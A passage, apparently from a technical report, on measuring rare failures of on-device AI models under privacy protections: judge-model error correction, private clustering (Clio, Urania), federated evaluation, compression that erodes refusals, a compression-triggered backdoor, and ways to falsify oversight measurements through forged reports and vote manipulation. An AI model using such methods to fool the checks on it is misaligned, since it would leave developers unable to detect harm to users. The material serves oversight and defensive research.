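MagicSchool's analysts could read what the judges had flagged. By contrast, with a TEE that releases only totals, the developer in the example would learn that the judge had flagged 10,089 outputs, but not which 90 were actually harmful. A slower and better judge inside the TEE could recheck those 10,089, about 1% of the total. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 81 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. But the two judges may misjudge the same texts, which would leave more false flags.

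### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong. Let h be the share of outputs that are harmful, d the judge's detection rate, a its false-flag rate and q the share that it flags. The flags consist of harmful outputs that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so

q = d·h + a(1 − h) = a + h(d − a).

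Solving for h gives

h = (q − a) / (d − a),

or, in words, the flagged rate minus the false-flag rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-flag rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models.

In the example, q is 1.0089%. The formula gives (1.0089 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.01%, which matches the true rate of 100 harmful outputs in a million.

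But if the developer had measured the false-flag rate as 1.02% instead of 1%, the numerator would be 1.0089 − 1.02, which is negative, and the formula would give an estimate of −125 harmful outputs. With a measured rate of 0.98%, the estimate would be 325.

The same small mistake hardly matters when failures are common.

| Harmful outputs in a million | Flags | Estimate with 0.98% | Estimate with 1.02% |
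|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,089 | 325 | −125 |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 1,224 | 775 |
| 10,000 | 18,900 | 10,222 | 9,777 |
| 50,000 | 54,500 | 50,213 | 49,786 |

A judge can therefore measure how often summaries are wrong if 5% of them are, but this one can't measure a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with a judge that decided whether different reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points. The judge had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the judge matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs. For a developer, such a zero would mean that the harm was too rare for the judge to measure, not that it was absent.

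To measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within about 0.02 percentage points, the developer needs roughly 250,000 outputs that people have read and found harmless. Even if the developer knew the rate exactly, it couldn't reliably distinguish the 90 true flags from chance variation in the number of false flags, which has a standard deviation of about 100 in a million outputs. The privacy noise is negligible by comparison, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for ε = 1.

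### Testing a judge on text that people may read

The developer also has to measure the judge's error rates on text that people are allowed to read, and private text may be different. Anthropic ran into this problem in its program for outside researchers, who wrote questions that Claude answered for each conversation. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. They had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations. Anthropic writes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

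The judge's error rates can also differ between the models it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of measured error rates for several models assumes that the rates are the same for all of them. Suppose a new model writes longer answers, and the judge flags 1.1% of the harmless ones instead of 1%. The formula would give about 1,100 more harmful outputs per million, even if the new model produced no more of them.

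A new version of the judge can distort the figures even more. When a supplier upgraded one of MagicSchool's judge models, the share of answers that passed the test for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff investigated and found that only the measurement had changed. They would have had much less evidence to work with if the answers had been sealed in a TEE. An open-weight judge such as Gemma at least stays the same until the developer replaces it.

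### When the judge has no word for the failure

The correction also assumes that the judge checks for the right problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The reviewers found 30 recurring problems, such as orders that went through without a clear confirmation. The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies, and half of the 30 problems fit none of these categories.

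The judge had noticed many of them anyway. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described trouble with the shopping cart or the confirmation. It scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes triggered the system's alarm, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

Zhang and colleagues could read the notes and work out what had happened. A histogram from a TEE would have shown only an apparent problem with brand voice. The correction formula can't help, because it adjusts the number of flags in a category that somebody has already defined. In one batch, the alarm flagged nothing although reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so the formula would have had no flags to adjust.

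### Clio: finding patterns that nobody defined

Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, to find unexpected patterns in conversations with its hosted models. Outside research groups used the tool for their studies.

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. Another model gives each remaining cluster a title and a short description, and a final check removes any cluster that still contains private information. An analyst can then browse thousands of topics without listing them beforehand. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

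Clio revealed a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flagged harmless statistics about Dungeons & Dragons monsters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This suggests clustering could also help with the judge's false flags. If the 90 true flags share a cause, they may form a recognizable group among the 10,089 flags. But some false flags would form groups too, as the Dungeons & Dragons conversations did.

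For these safety investigations, however, Anthropic switched off some of the privacy protections. It kept the small clusters, skipped the last check and could trace results back to accounts. A few authorized employees could also read suspicious conversations. Anthropic could do this because the conversations were already on its servers. The maker of an on-device model would have to do without these steps or ask users to give up the privacy that running the model locally was meant to provide.

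Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio, with its privacy protections on, is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also relies on instructions to models and minimum cluster sizes to protect privacy, rather than a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that such a system can leak private information about an individual.

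### Urania: clustering with differential privacy

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this approach that satisfies differential privacy. It also summarizes conversations and converts them into embeddings, but it adds noise when choosing cluster centers. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest center, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

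To describe a cluster, Urania takes a sample of its conversations and has a model pick up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. It counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A model then writes the cluster's title from these keywords alone.

Urania loses much of the detail. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the title generated without differential privacy was "Russian Language Support and Communication." Urania's title was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology," probably because "Russian" was not among the 200 keywords. A cluster of summaries that reversed medical results could similarly be titled "Health Information and Documents."

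Liu and colleagues also measured how many of the non-private version's topics Urania found. At a total ε of about 17, it produced about 3,700 clusters and found 72% of the topics. At a total ε of about 5, which is still weak protection, it produced 300 clusters and found 8%. They suspect the private clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which.

A judge model nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

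### Why rare failures stay hidden

Differential privacy has to suppress rare clusters, just as Gboard has to hide rare words, because their appearance alone could identify one person.

Some versions of Urania also build their keyword list from the private conversations, and a word can get onto the list only if it appears in enough of them. If each conversation may contribute up to k words, Urania sets ε′ = ε/k and δ′ = δ/k, adds noise to the number of conversations that contain the word, and accepts the word only if the result is greater than

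τ = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1)δ′)],

rounded up to a whole number. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, τ is 14 if each conversation contributes one word and 66 if it contributes five. In the latter case, a word that appears in 66 conversations has slightly less than an even chance of being accepted, and a word that appears in only one has almost none.

Clusters are harder still, because the algorithm first has to find a center for them. If forty people receive a summary that reverses a diagnosis, their conversations are probably too few to get their own center. Urania would assign them to the nearest large cluster, perhaps one about ordinary medical questions, where they would go unnoticed.

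More data helps. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations and reported about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, which is very strong protection for each conversation. They also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, or about one in every 42,000 conversations. A pattern that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would therefore not have appeared, even if the algorithm had grouped its conversations perfectly.

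These were hosted conversations, and the clusters described what people asked for. To look for unforeseen failures, a developer could have a judge write a sentence about what went wrong in each output, then cluster those descriptions. For data from phones, this would have to happen inside a TEE, and Tandon lists private clustering there as future work too.

Until then, a developer will most likely learn of an unforeseen failure on a phone when somebody notices it and shares the text. The developer can turn that report into a question, such as whether a summary reverses a test result, and have a judge in a TEE answer it for every transcript users have agreed to send.

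## Can the devices test the model themselves and return only scores?

A judge in a TEE can examine only the transcripts that users have agreed to send. The developer can instead send the test to the phones and leave the data there. In federated evaluation, many devices test a model, usually on their own data, and return only scores.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple has phones test models and return the scores. On phones whose owners have opted in, a feature can save a random sample of its interactions in an encrypted store, which deletes old entries. The phone periodically downloads a list of test tasks, each with conditions such as a device type or an operating system version, and picks one whose conditions it meets. It downloads whatever the task needs, such as a new model, runs the test on the saved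 examples, and sends the scores to Apple. The server ends the task once it has enough results or the task's time limit has passed.

Counting edits or blocked senders only measures the model people already use, while a test can also measure one that nobody has used yet. For example, phones could replay last week's dictation through a new speech model overnight, and Apple would know by morning whether it made fewer errors. Apple uses such tests to find promising candidates, then compares them with the current version in live experiments. A test can also catch errors that the phone's owner never noticed, if the phone has a correct answer to compare with.

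### Where does the correct answer come from?

A keyboard that predicts the next word can check its prediction against the word the user then types. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google's keyboard team ran on-device tests of its latest models during training. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) tested whether adapting the model to each user would improve its predictions. Each phone split its saved text by date, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. It scored the standard model on the test portion, trained a personal copy on the rest, scored that copy on the same test portion, and uploaded the difference between the two scores.

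More than 500,000 phones reported results. The best training settings raised average accuracy from 16.6% to 19%, but one of the other settings lowered it by 1.9 points. Google also looked at how the changes were distributed across users, because average accuracy can rise even when the model gets worse for some of them. One setting raised average accuracy by 1.8 points and another by 1.5, but 39% of users gained at least 2 points with the second, compared with 29% with the first.

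Speech recognition is harder to score because the phone has no correct transcript to compare with the model's output. Users' corrections would reveal only the errors they notice. Apple therefore used another model to estimate the probability that each transcribed word was correct, and calculated an error rate from these estimates. On 3,654 requests that people had transcribed by hand, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%. On 300,000 requests stored on users' phones, the estimate was 13.1%. Apple traced the difference to its test set, which left out recordings that contained only background noise.

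However, the method can miss an increase in the number of words the recognizer drops. A dropped word gets no confidence score, so Apple added a fixed correction for missing words. If an update made the recognizer drop "not" more often, the estimated error rate would barely change.

Summaries and advice have no reference answer, so the phone would need a judge model to score them, with all the weaknesses of such judges. Simple automatic scores can miss the worst outputs. *FedMentor* (2025), a study of language models for mental health, reports the average toxicity of responses and the share below a toxicity threshold for each participating client. It recorded the most toxic response only in its centralized test, not in its federated one. One dangerous reply among a thousand would hardly affect the average, and a politely worded reply that encouraged someone to stop taking their medication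 might not count as toxic.

Hospitals can run better tests because experts can label the data. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform that sends models to hospitals and collects only the scores. In its largest use, 32 institutions tested 41 models that outline brain tumors on scans. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report that the models did well on average but their performance dropped at some institutions. They conclude that current models may need adapting to each institution before widespread use. A phone maker would need separate scores for each language and device type to find such drops.

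A better score also doesn't guarantee a much better product. When Apple tuned the selection of news stories in its Stocks app on users' phones, one round of tuning reduced the prediction error by 86%, and people then read 1.98% more articles a day. Another round, with a different definition of success, reduced the error by only 23% but increased reading by 1.87%, almost as much.

### Sending every phone the same questions

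The developer can write the test prompts itself, so that it knows the correct responses. It might send phones a family chat in which Maria's biopsy came back negative, a question with a false premise and a request for help with fraud. These prompts contain nothing private, so the phone can return the model's full answers for staff to read, unless the model has adapted to its owner and its answers might reveal private information. The results don't measure how often the model fails in real use, because the developer chose the prompts, but they can show whether the model works properly on each kind of device.

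Running identical prompts on many phones can reveal differences that a single laboratory run would miss, because phones that appear to run the same model may not. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an app developer describes running the same 50 test cases on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max with the same test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 16 completed 30 and the 17 Pro Max completed 49. An Apple employee explained that the iPhone 16 runs a model with 3 billion parameters, while the 17 Pro Max runs one with 20 billion.

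The same model file can give different answers on different devices. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran the same compressed model, LFM2 2.6B, on a Mac and a small Qualcomm computer board, using the same multiple-choice questions about drone missions. The model scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, a difference that chance could explain. But its answers differed on 224 of the 1,999 questions, about one in nine. Only the Mac's answer was right on 79 of these and only the board's on 59, so the overall scores stayed close. When Michelson and colleagues repeated 20 of these questions three times on each machine, every disagreement reappeared.

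They did not find the exact cause, but small rounding differences can add up during a model's calculations. The inference engine, the software that performs these calculations, can also affect results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pape and colleagues changed only the engine. One model's accuracy on math problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines, and the success rate of attempts to talk a model out of its rules shifted by 8.9 points.

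An operating system update can break a model on one generation of hardware. In *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, another post on Apple's forum, the maker of an audio app reports that its model began to crash or produce garbage on Macs with the M1 chip after an update. The same files worked on newer Macs. Running a few test prompts after every update could catch a fault like this within a day.

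A laboratory with one phone of each kind could find many of these problems. Tests across the fleet also cover combinations that nobody thought to try, such as an old phone with a new operating system and a half-finished model update. To find these problems, the developer needs a variety of devices more than a large number of them, because identical phones will normally give the same answer if the model always picks its most likely next word.

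### Can compression weaken a model's refusals?

Kaya's tests of three small models showed that compression can make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether a developer could skip safety tests if a compressed copy still wrote good answers. This larger study compared 51 combinations of six models and several formats.

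The results show that a compressed copy can keep its answer quality and still refuse far fewer harmful requests. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, produced 11 of the copies. In seven of them, answer quality stayed about the same or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. In GGUF, a family of formats common on personal computers, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in copies with 4 bits or more, as measured by the judge model. The effect on refusals therefore depended heavily on the compression method, even at the same number of bits.

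Judge models labeled the answers, without human reviewers. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers it checked, and all of the dangerous copies were still classified as dangerous using its labels. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters and all prompts were in English, so the results may not carry over to larger models or other languages. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression raised the success rate of harmful requests by 4.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of prompts and lowered it by 0.7 points for a 13-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with small models being more fragile, but two models are too few to establish that.

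Compression can also bring back information that a developer tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit compression by publishing a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once a user compresses it.

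*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven compressed models in an Android chat app. Three of them (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests. The study didn't test the uncompressed originals, so it can't show how much compression contributed. It does show that a phone can run a model that refuses few harmful requests.

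Laboratory tests that include harmful requests can find most of these faults before release. A short version of the same tests on users' phones would then check that the model still refuses those requests when it runs on the phone's hardware and software.

### Time, heat and battery

Testing a model takes less computing than training it, because the phone only has to run the model, but it still takes time. On the Qualcomm board, LFM2 needed about 6.3 seconds to pick one letter. At that speed, 20 questions take about two minutes and 2,000 take three and a half hours. During the full run, the board's graphics processor reached 91°C. Written answers would take longer, and so would running a judge model to read them.

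Phones also slow down as they heat up. In *Phase Matters* (2026), a model that describes images ran continuously for 15 minutes on a mobile chip. The main processor reached 82°C and had to slow down, while the chip's AI accelerator leveled off at 66°C. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) found that running language models on mobile devices takes more time and energy than running them on servers that process many requests together. Developers should therefore run fixed prompts on a server unless they want to test the phone itself.

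The devices can also divide the work. A hundred similar phones could answer 20 questions each and complete a 2,000-question test in about two minutes per phone.

### Which phones never report?

Apple's system runs tests only when a phone is idle, plugged in and on an unmetered network, to spare the user's battery and data plan. Google sets the same conditions. These rules exclude phones that are offline, in constant use or connected only through a mobile plan. Tests on an idle, charging phone also miss failures that occur only when memory is short or the battery is low.

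Eligible phones may not stay eligible for long. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) examined a week of records from 136,000 mobile users and found that up to 70% were available for less than 10 minutes at a time. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that 6% to 10% of devices dropped out of a task in Google's system, which had about 10 million active devices a day. Google compensated by selecting 130% of the number of devices it needed, but the extra devices may not be similar to the ones that dropped out.

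Slow phones are the most likely to drop out. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) found that the same language model ran 42 times slower on one phone than on another. A test that takes one minute on the fast phone would take 42 minutes on the slow one, and the owner may well unplug the phone before the test finishes. Apple's system can cancel a test when the phone is unplugged. Some older phones don't have enough memory to run the model at all. The results would then come mostly from newer, more expensive phones, where the model may work best.

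Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, simulated this kind of bias. They used scores from devices to choose among several versions of a model and made devices with better scores more likely to report. When few devices took part, the version chosen for one image-recognition task was wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing among the ten categories. The bias did little damage on two of the four datasets. It did the most damage where some versions worked perfectly on a few devices but badly overall.

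Weighting the results by phone type, or keeping a test open until enough phones of each type have returned scores, can reduce the bias, but neither helps with types that never return any.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose 10,000 phones each test the model on 20 of their owner's past requests, and none of the 200,000 answers is harmful. If the requests were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 3 in 200,000.

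But one person's requests tend to resemble each other. Someone with diabetes may ask about insulin again and again, and someone who never asks about medicine tells the developer nothing about medical advice, however many requests the phone tests. Statisticians describe this with the within-device correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, two results from the same phone are no more alike than results from different phones. At ρ = 1, all results from one phone are the same. If N phones test m examples each, the results carry about as much information as

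n = N·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With N = 10,000, m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and n is about 41,700. Zero failures then still allow a rate of 3 in 41,700, or about 7 in 100,000. In a fleet that handles 100 million requests a day, that could mean around 7,000 harmful answers daily.

The formula is an approximation, but a simple case gives nearly the same result. Suppose the model never fails on most phones but fails one time in five on a few (ρ = 0.2). Testing twenty examples on each phone would reveal almost every affected phone. Zero failures would then mean that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 phones are affected. Since those phones fail a fifth of the time, the overall failure rate would be below about 6 in 100,000.

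More phones help much more than more examples per phone, as the table shows for ρ = 0.2.

| Phones | Examples per phone | Equivalent independent examples | Failure rate still possible after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 30 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 41,700 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 49,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |

The 10,000 phones can never provide more information than 50,000 independent examples, however many examples they test. This suits the phones' limits, since in a large fleet each phone can do a minute of work instead of an hour. The value of ρ depends on the failure, and the developer has to estimate it from failures that do occur. All these bounds assume that the phones resemble the rest of the fleet, report their true results and detect every failure.

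Estimating an average score takes fewer devices than detecting a rare failure. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) describes Oort, a system that recruits only as many devices as the desired accuracy requires. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to differ from the true value by chance. For scores between 0 and 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen devices are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

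### What can a score reveal?

Karargyris and colleagues note that scores generally contain far less information than the updates phones send when they help train a model. A single accuracy figure, for example, reveals little about the messages used to calculate it. But a score can still reveal personal information if the task is narrow enough. Apple's system lets a task require a certain kind of stored data, such as recordings from dictation rather than requests to the assistant. If a task ran only on phones with saved questions about HIV, any reply would reveal that the user's phone contained such questions.

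Repeated tests reveal more about users than a single test does. Each round of Apple's news tuning collected millions of scores from thousands of phones, and one run took 42 rounds. Apple removed user and device identifiers but stored each phone's results separately, which gave it more flexibility at a somewhat greater privacy risk. Paulik and colleagues compare this with a Google system that kept only the combined results. Secure aggregation or a TEE can hide the individual scores, and adding noise can protect the total.

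The noise can make a small test useless. When Kuo and colleagues compared 16 versions of a model with a total ε of 1 and sampled fewer than 1% of devices, choosing by the noisy scores was about as good as choosing at random. Their largest dataset had only 10,000 test devices, so these samples had fewer than 100. The noise on each average score has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points with 100 devices, but it would be about 0.02 points with 100,000, which is too small to matter in most comparisons between two models.

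## How easily can the measurements be falsified?

The error margins so far allow for chance and privacy noise. They hold only if each participant is a real phone that accurately reports what happened on it. The developer can't confirm this by reading the answers, because these systems hide them.

Several groups could benefit from falsifying the measurements. A rival might invent failures to make a competitor's model look dangerous. People who have found a prompt that gets the model to help with fraud might hide how often it works, so that the developer doesn't fix it. A campaign could send thousands of complaints about refusals to push the developer into relaxing the model's rules. The developer may also prefer a low failure rate, particularly if customers or regulators will see it.

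### How few votes it takes

Public leaderboards can be easy to manipulate when anyone can take part. On LMArena, people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) added simulated dishonest votes to more than 100,000 real ones. Raising a model by two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or under 2% of the total. With up to 10,000, some of the 55 models rose by as many as 20 places. Even votes on two other models helped, because a model's rank depends on how strong its competitors appear.

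The same approach can lower a competitor's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that moving a high-ranked model down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Models with few votes are easier to move. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took 381 votes, compared with 3,127 for the model in fifth place.

One method that Fleisig and colleagues tested works even with honest votes. The attacker writes every prompt in a language in which the favored model does well. A rival could do the reverse to a translation app by using it only for a dialect it handles badly and truthfully reporting each mistake. Because every report would be genuine, checking them individually can't reveal that the overall failure rate is too high. The developer can reduce the effect by weighting each language by its normal share of use, if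 it knows that share.

### Why privacy noise makes forgery more effective

Local differential privacy also makes the measurements easier to falsify. Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed that a phone can distort the result more by forging the randomized message it sends than by lying about its data.

Suppose Ben wants to report a failure that never happened. He could falsify his phone's data to show a failure and let the phone randomize the answer as usual. Or he could forge the message by skipping the randomization and sending "yes." The server can't detect either, because at ε = 1 an unaltered phone without a failure also sends "yes" 27% of the time.

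Forging does more damage because of how the developer corrects for the noise. A real failure raises the chance of a "yes" by only 46 percentage points, from 27% to 73%. To make up for this weak signal, the developer divides by 0.46, which magnifies every message, including the forged ones. Changing m of n messages from "no" to "yes" raises the estimated failure rate by

(m/n) × (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

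The second factor is 2.16 at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 0.1. For small ε it is close to 2/ε, so m forged messages cause an error of order m/(εn). If m phones use false data but don't forge their messages, they shift the result by at most m/n on average.

The difference matters most for someone who wants to hide failures. A phone that had no failure can't lower the estimate by lying about its true answer, which is already "no." But the developer expects 27% of such phones to send "yes" and subtracts that amount from the total, so one that always sends "no" lowers the estimate by 0.27/0.46, or about 0.58 failures.

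Suppose 100 million phones answer at ε = 1 and the model failed on 0.1% of them, or 100,000. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0096 percentage points, so the failure rate is about ten standard deviations above zero and the developer would almost certainly notice it. But if about 172,000 of the phones (0.17%) always send "no," they cancel out all 100,000 failures. This is because the failures add only about 46,000 "yes" messages to a total of about 27 million, and the forgers remove about the same number.

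Stronger privacy makes this attack cheaper, as the table shows for the same fleet and failure rate.

| ε | Failure rate in standard deviations above zero | Phones needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 65,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 172,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 635,000 |
| 4 | 73 | 5.1 million |

Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved that an attack of this size is possible against every system in which phones randomize their own answers and send them to the server without a longer exchange. The attacker can make the messages look like those from an honest population with a different failure rate, and no statistical analysis can reliably tell the two apart.

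Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. With d categories, m forgers among n phones can cause a total error across all categories of order m√d/(εn). The results become useless once the forgers' share of phones reaches roughly ε/√d, which Cheu, Smith and Ullman call the breakdown point. At ε = 1 and 10,000 possible words, the breakdown point is about 1% of phones, ignoring constant factors. The error in any single category grows much more slowly with d.

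The format of each phone's report also affects how much a forger can distort the results. When each phone sends a row with one bit per category, an honest phone starts with a single 1, but a forger can set as many bits as it likes and inflate several categories at once. The total error can then grow in proportion to d, the number of categories, instead of √d. The most resistant designs compress each phone's report into one bit, which limits how much a forged report can change the results.

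### Can the developer spot the forged messages?

Long rows of bits can reveal that a report is forged. Someone who wants to inflate the count for "refused a harmless request" might set that bit to 1 in every fake row, then set a few others at random so that each row has a typical number of 1s. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that looks for statistical irregularities in such rows. In most tests of the standard attack, it reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for an earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of the rows it flags that are actually fake, and a perfect score is 1.

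Li and colleagues then designed a stealthier attack, in which the number of 1s varies from one fake row to the next, as it does among honest phones. Individual fakes became hard to identify, but a second test still detected that an attack was under way, with 100% accuracy in almost every setting. A developer would then at least know to distrust the result. Neither test can detect phones that falsify their data and then add noise correctly, because their messages follow the same rules as everyone else's.

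For a yes-or-no question, each message is a single bit, so the developer can't spot a forgery by examining one message. The developer could instead look for phones that never send "yes." An honest phone that had no failures and drew fresh noise each day at ε = 1 would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sending 30 "no" answers in a row. But the developer would have to link a month of answers to one phone, which would also reveal much more about honest users. Forgers could also avoid suspicion by sending an occasional "yes."

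### How exposed is each kind of measurement?

The table compares what one fake participant can do.

| Measurement | Effect of one fake participant |
|---|---|
| Complaint or rating | One more report among few |
| Noisy yes-or-no answer at ε = 1 | Adds about 1.6 failures or removes 0.6 |
| Secure sum without a check on values | Can change the total by any amount |
| Secure sum limited to 0 or 1 per phone | Adds one failure |
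| Federated score | Counts as one of the scores collected |

Fake reports can easily distort opt-in data because genuine reports are scarce. If a developer that usually gets 100 reports of mistranslations a month suddenly gets 150, someone may have invented the extra 50. A thumbs-down alone gives an engineer nothing to check. A report that includes the full text is harder to fake because the engineer can try to reproduce the error, but the sender may still have left out an earlier instruction that told the model to give a bad answer.

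In a secure sum, the server can't read the individual values, so it can't tell if one phone sent 5,000 instead of 1. A phone can also lower the total. If numbers wrap around at 1,000, as in the simplified version of Google's protocol, sending 900 has the same effect as subtracting 100. A program in a TEE can read each value and cap it, so this problem mainly affects systems that keep the values encrypted.

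Once such a system limits each phone to sending 0 or 1, hiding failures is much harder than with local noise. A fake phone that sends 0 doesn't change the failure count, so to erase 100,000 failures, an attacker would need to control the phones on which they occurred. Fake phones can still lower the failure rate by adding participants, but halving it would take as many fake phones as real ones.

Federated scores are vulnerable because a test may need few phones. About 18,400 phones are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.01, but 184 of them (1%) can shift the average by that much if they report 0 instead of 1. If phones are selected at random, an attacker would need to control about 1% of the whole fleet to expect 184 of them to be selected. In Apple's system, however, phones choose tasks from a list, and a task closes once enough results have arrived. An attacker who could imitate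 phones might send made-up scores immediately and close the task while real phones were still running the test.

### Proving that a report follows the rules

A range proof lets a phone show that its hidden value lies within an allowed range. For example, a phone can prove that its value x is 0 or 1, without revealing which, by proving that x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only for those two values.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) made such proofs efficient enough for large systems. The phone splits its value among several servers and sends each a piece of the proof. The servers exchange a few hundred bytes and either accept or reject the value without learning it. With five servers around the world, processing was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, compared with 267 times slower using an older kind of proof.

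The proof can't show that the value is true, so a phone that had no failure can still send a valid 1. In Prio, the total is correct only if all the servers are honest, although one honest server is enough to keep the values private.

When each phone adds noise to its own answer, the developer needs proof that the phone randomized the answer properly. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, use cryptography to stop a phone from choosing the randomized result itself. This removes the extra influence an attacker could gain by forging messages, but a phone can still use false data as the input.

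*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) closes that gap too, provided that a trusted component of the device, such as a secure chip or the operating system, signs the original data. The phone then proves that it applied the noise correctly to the signed value, without revealing the value. Each report takes the phone less than two seconds and the server 5 to 7 milliseconds. For 100 million phones, the server time totals between 140 and 195 hours, which a hundred processors could complete in about two hours.

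This works well for a location sensor or an electricity meter, where the trusted component records the measurement itself. A harmful answer is harder to certify. The trusted component would have to run the model and the judge, or at least check that nobody had tampered with them. It would also have to sign the judge's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. And the user could still choose prompts that make the model fail.

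### Making sure that each participant is a real phone

All these checks apply to single reports, so someone who controls thousands of fake phones can pass them thousands of times. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is a draft internet standard based on the same approach as Prio. It illustrates the problem with a survey of people's heights. If the system accepts only values from 80 to 250 centimeters, an attacker can't report a height of 400 centimeters but can submit many false reports of 250.

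Device attestation makes falsification more expensive. Each phone sends a cryptographic proof that it is a genuine device, and a limit on reports per phone keeps one device from being counted repeatedly. Without these measures, a single computer could imitate the 172,000 phones in the example. To get past them, an attacker would need malicious software on other people's phones or 172,000 real phones, which would cost $8.6 million at $50 per used phone. Attestation also excludes some honest participants, such as people who run a modified operating system.

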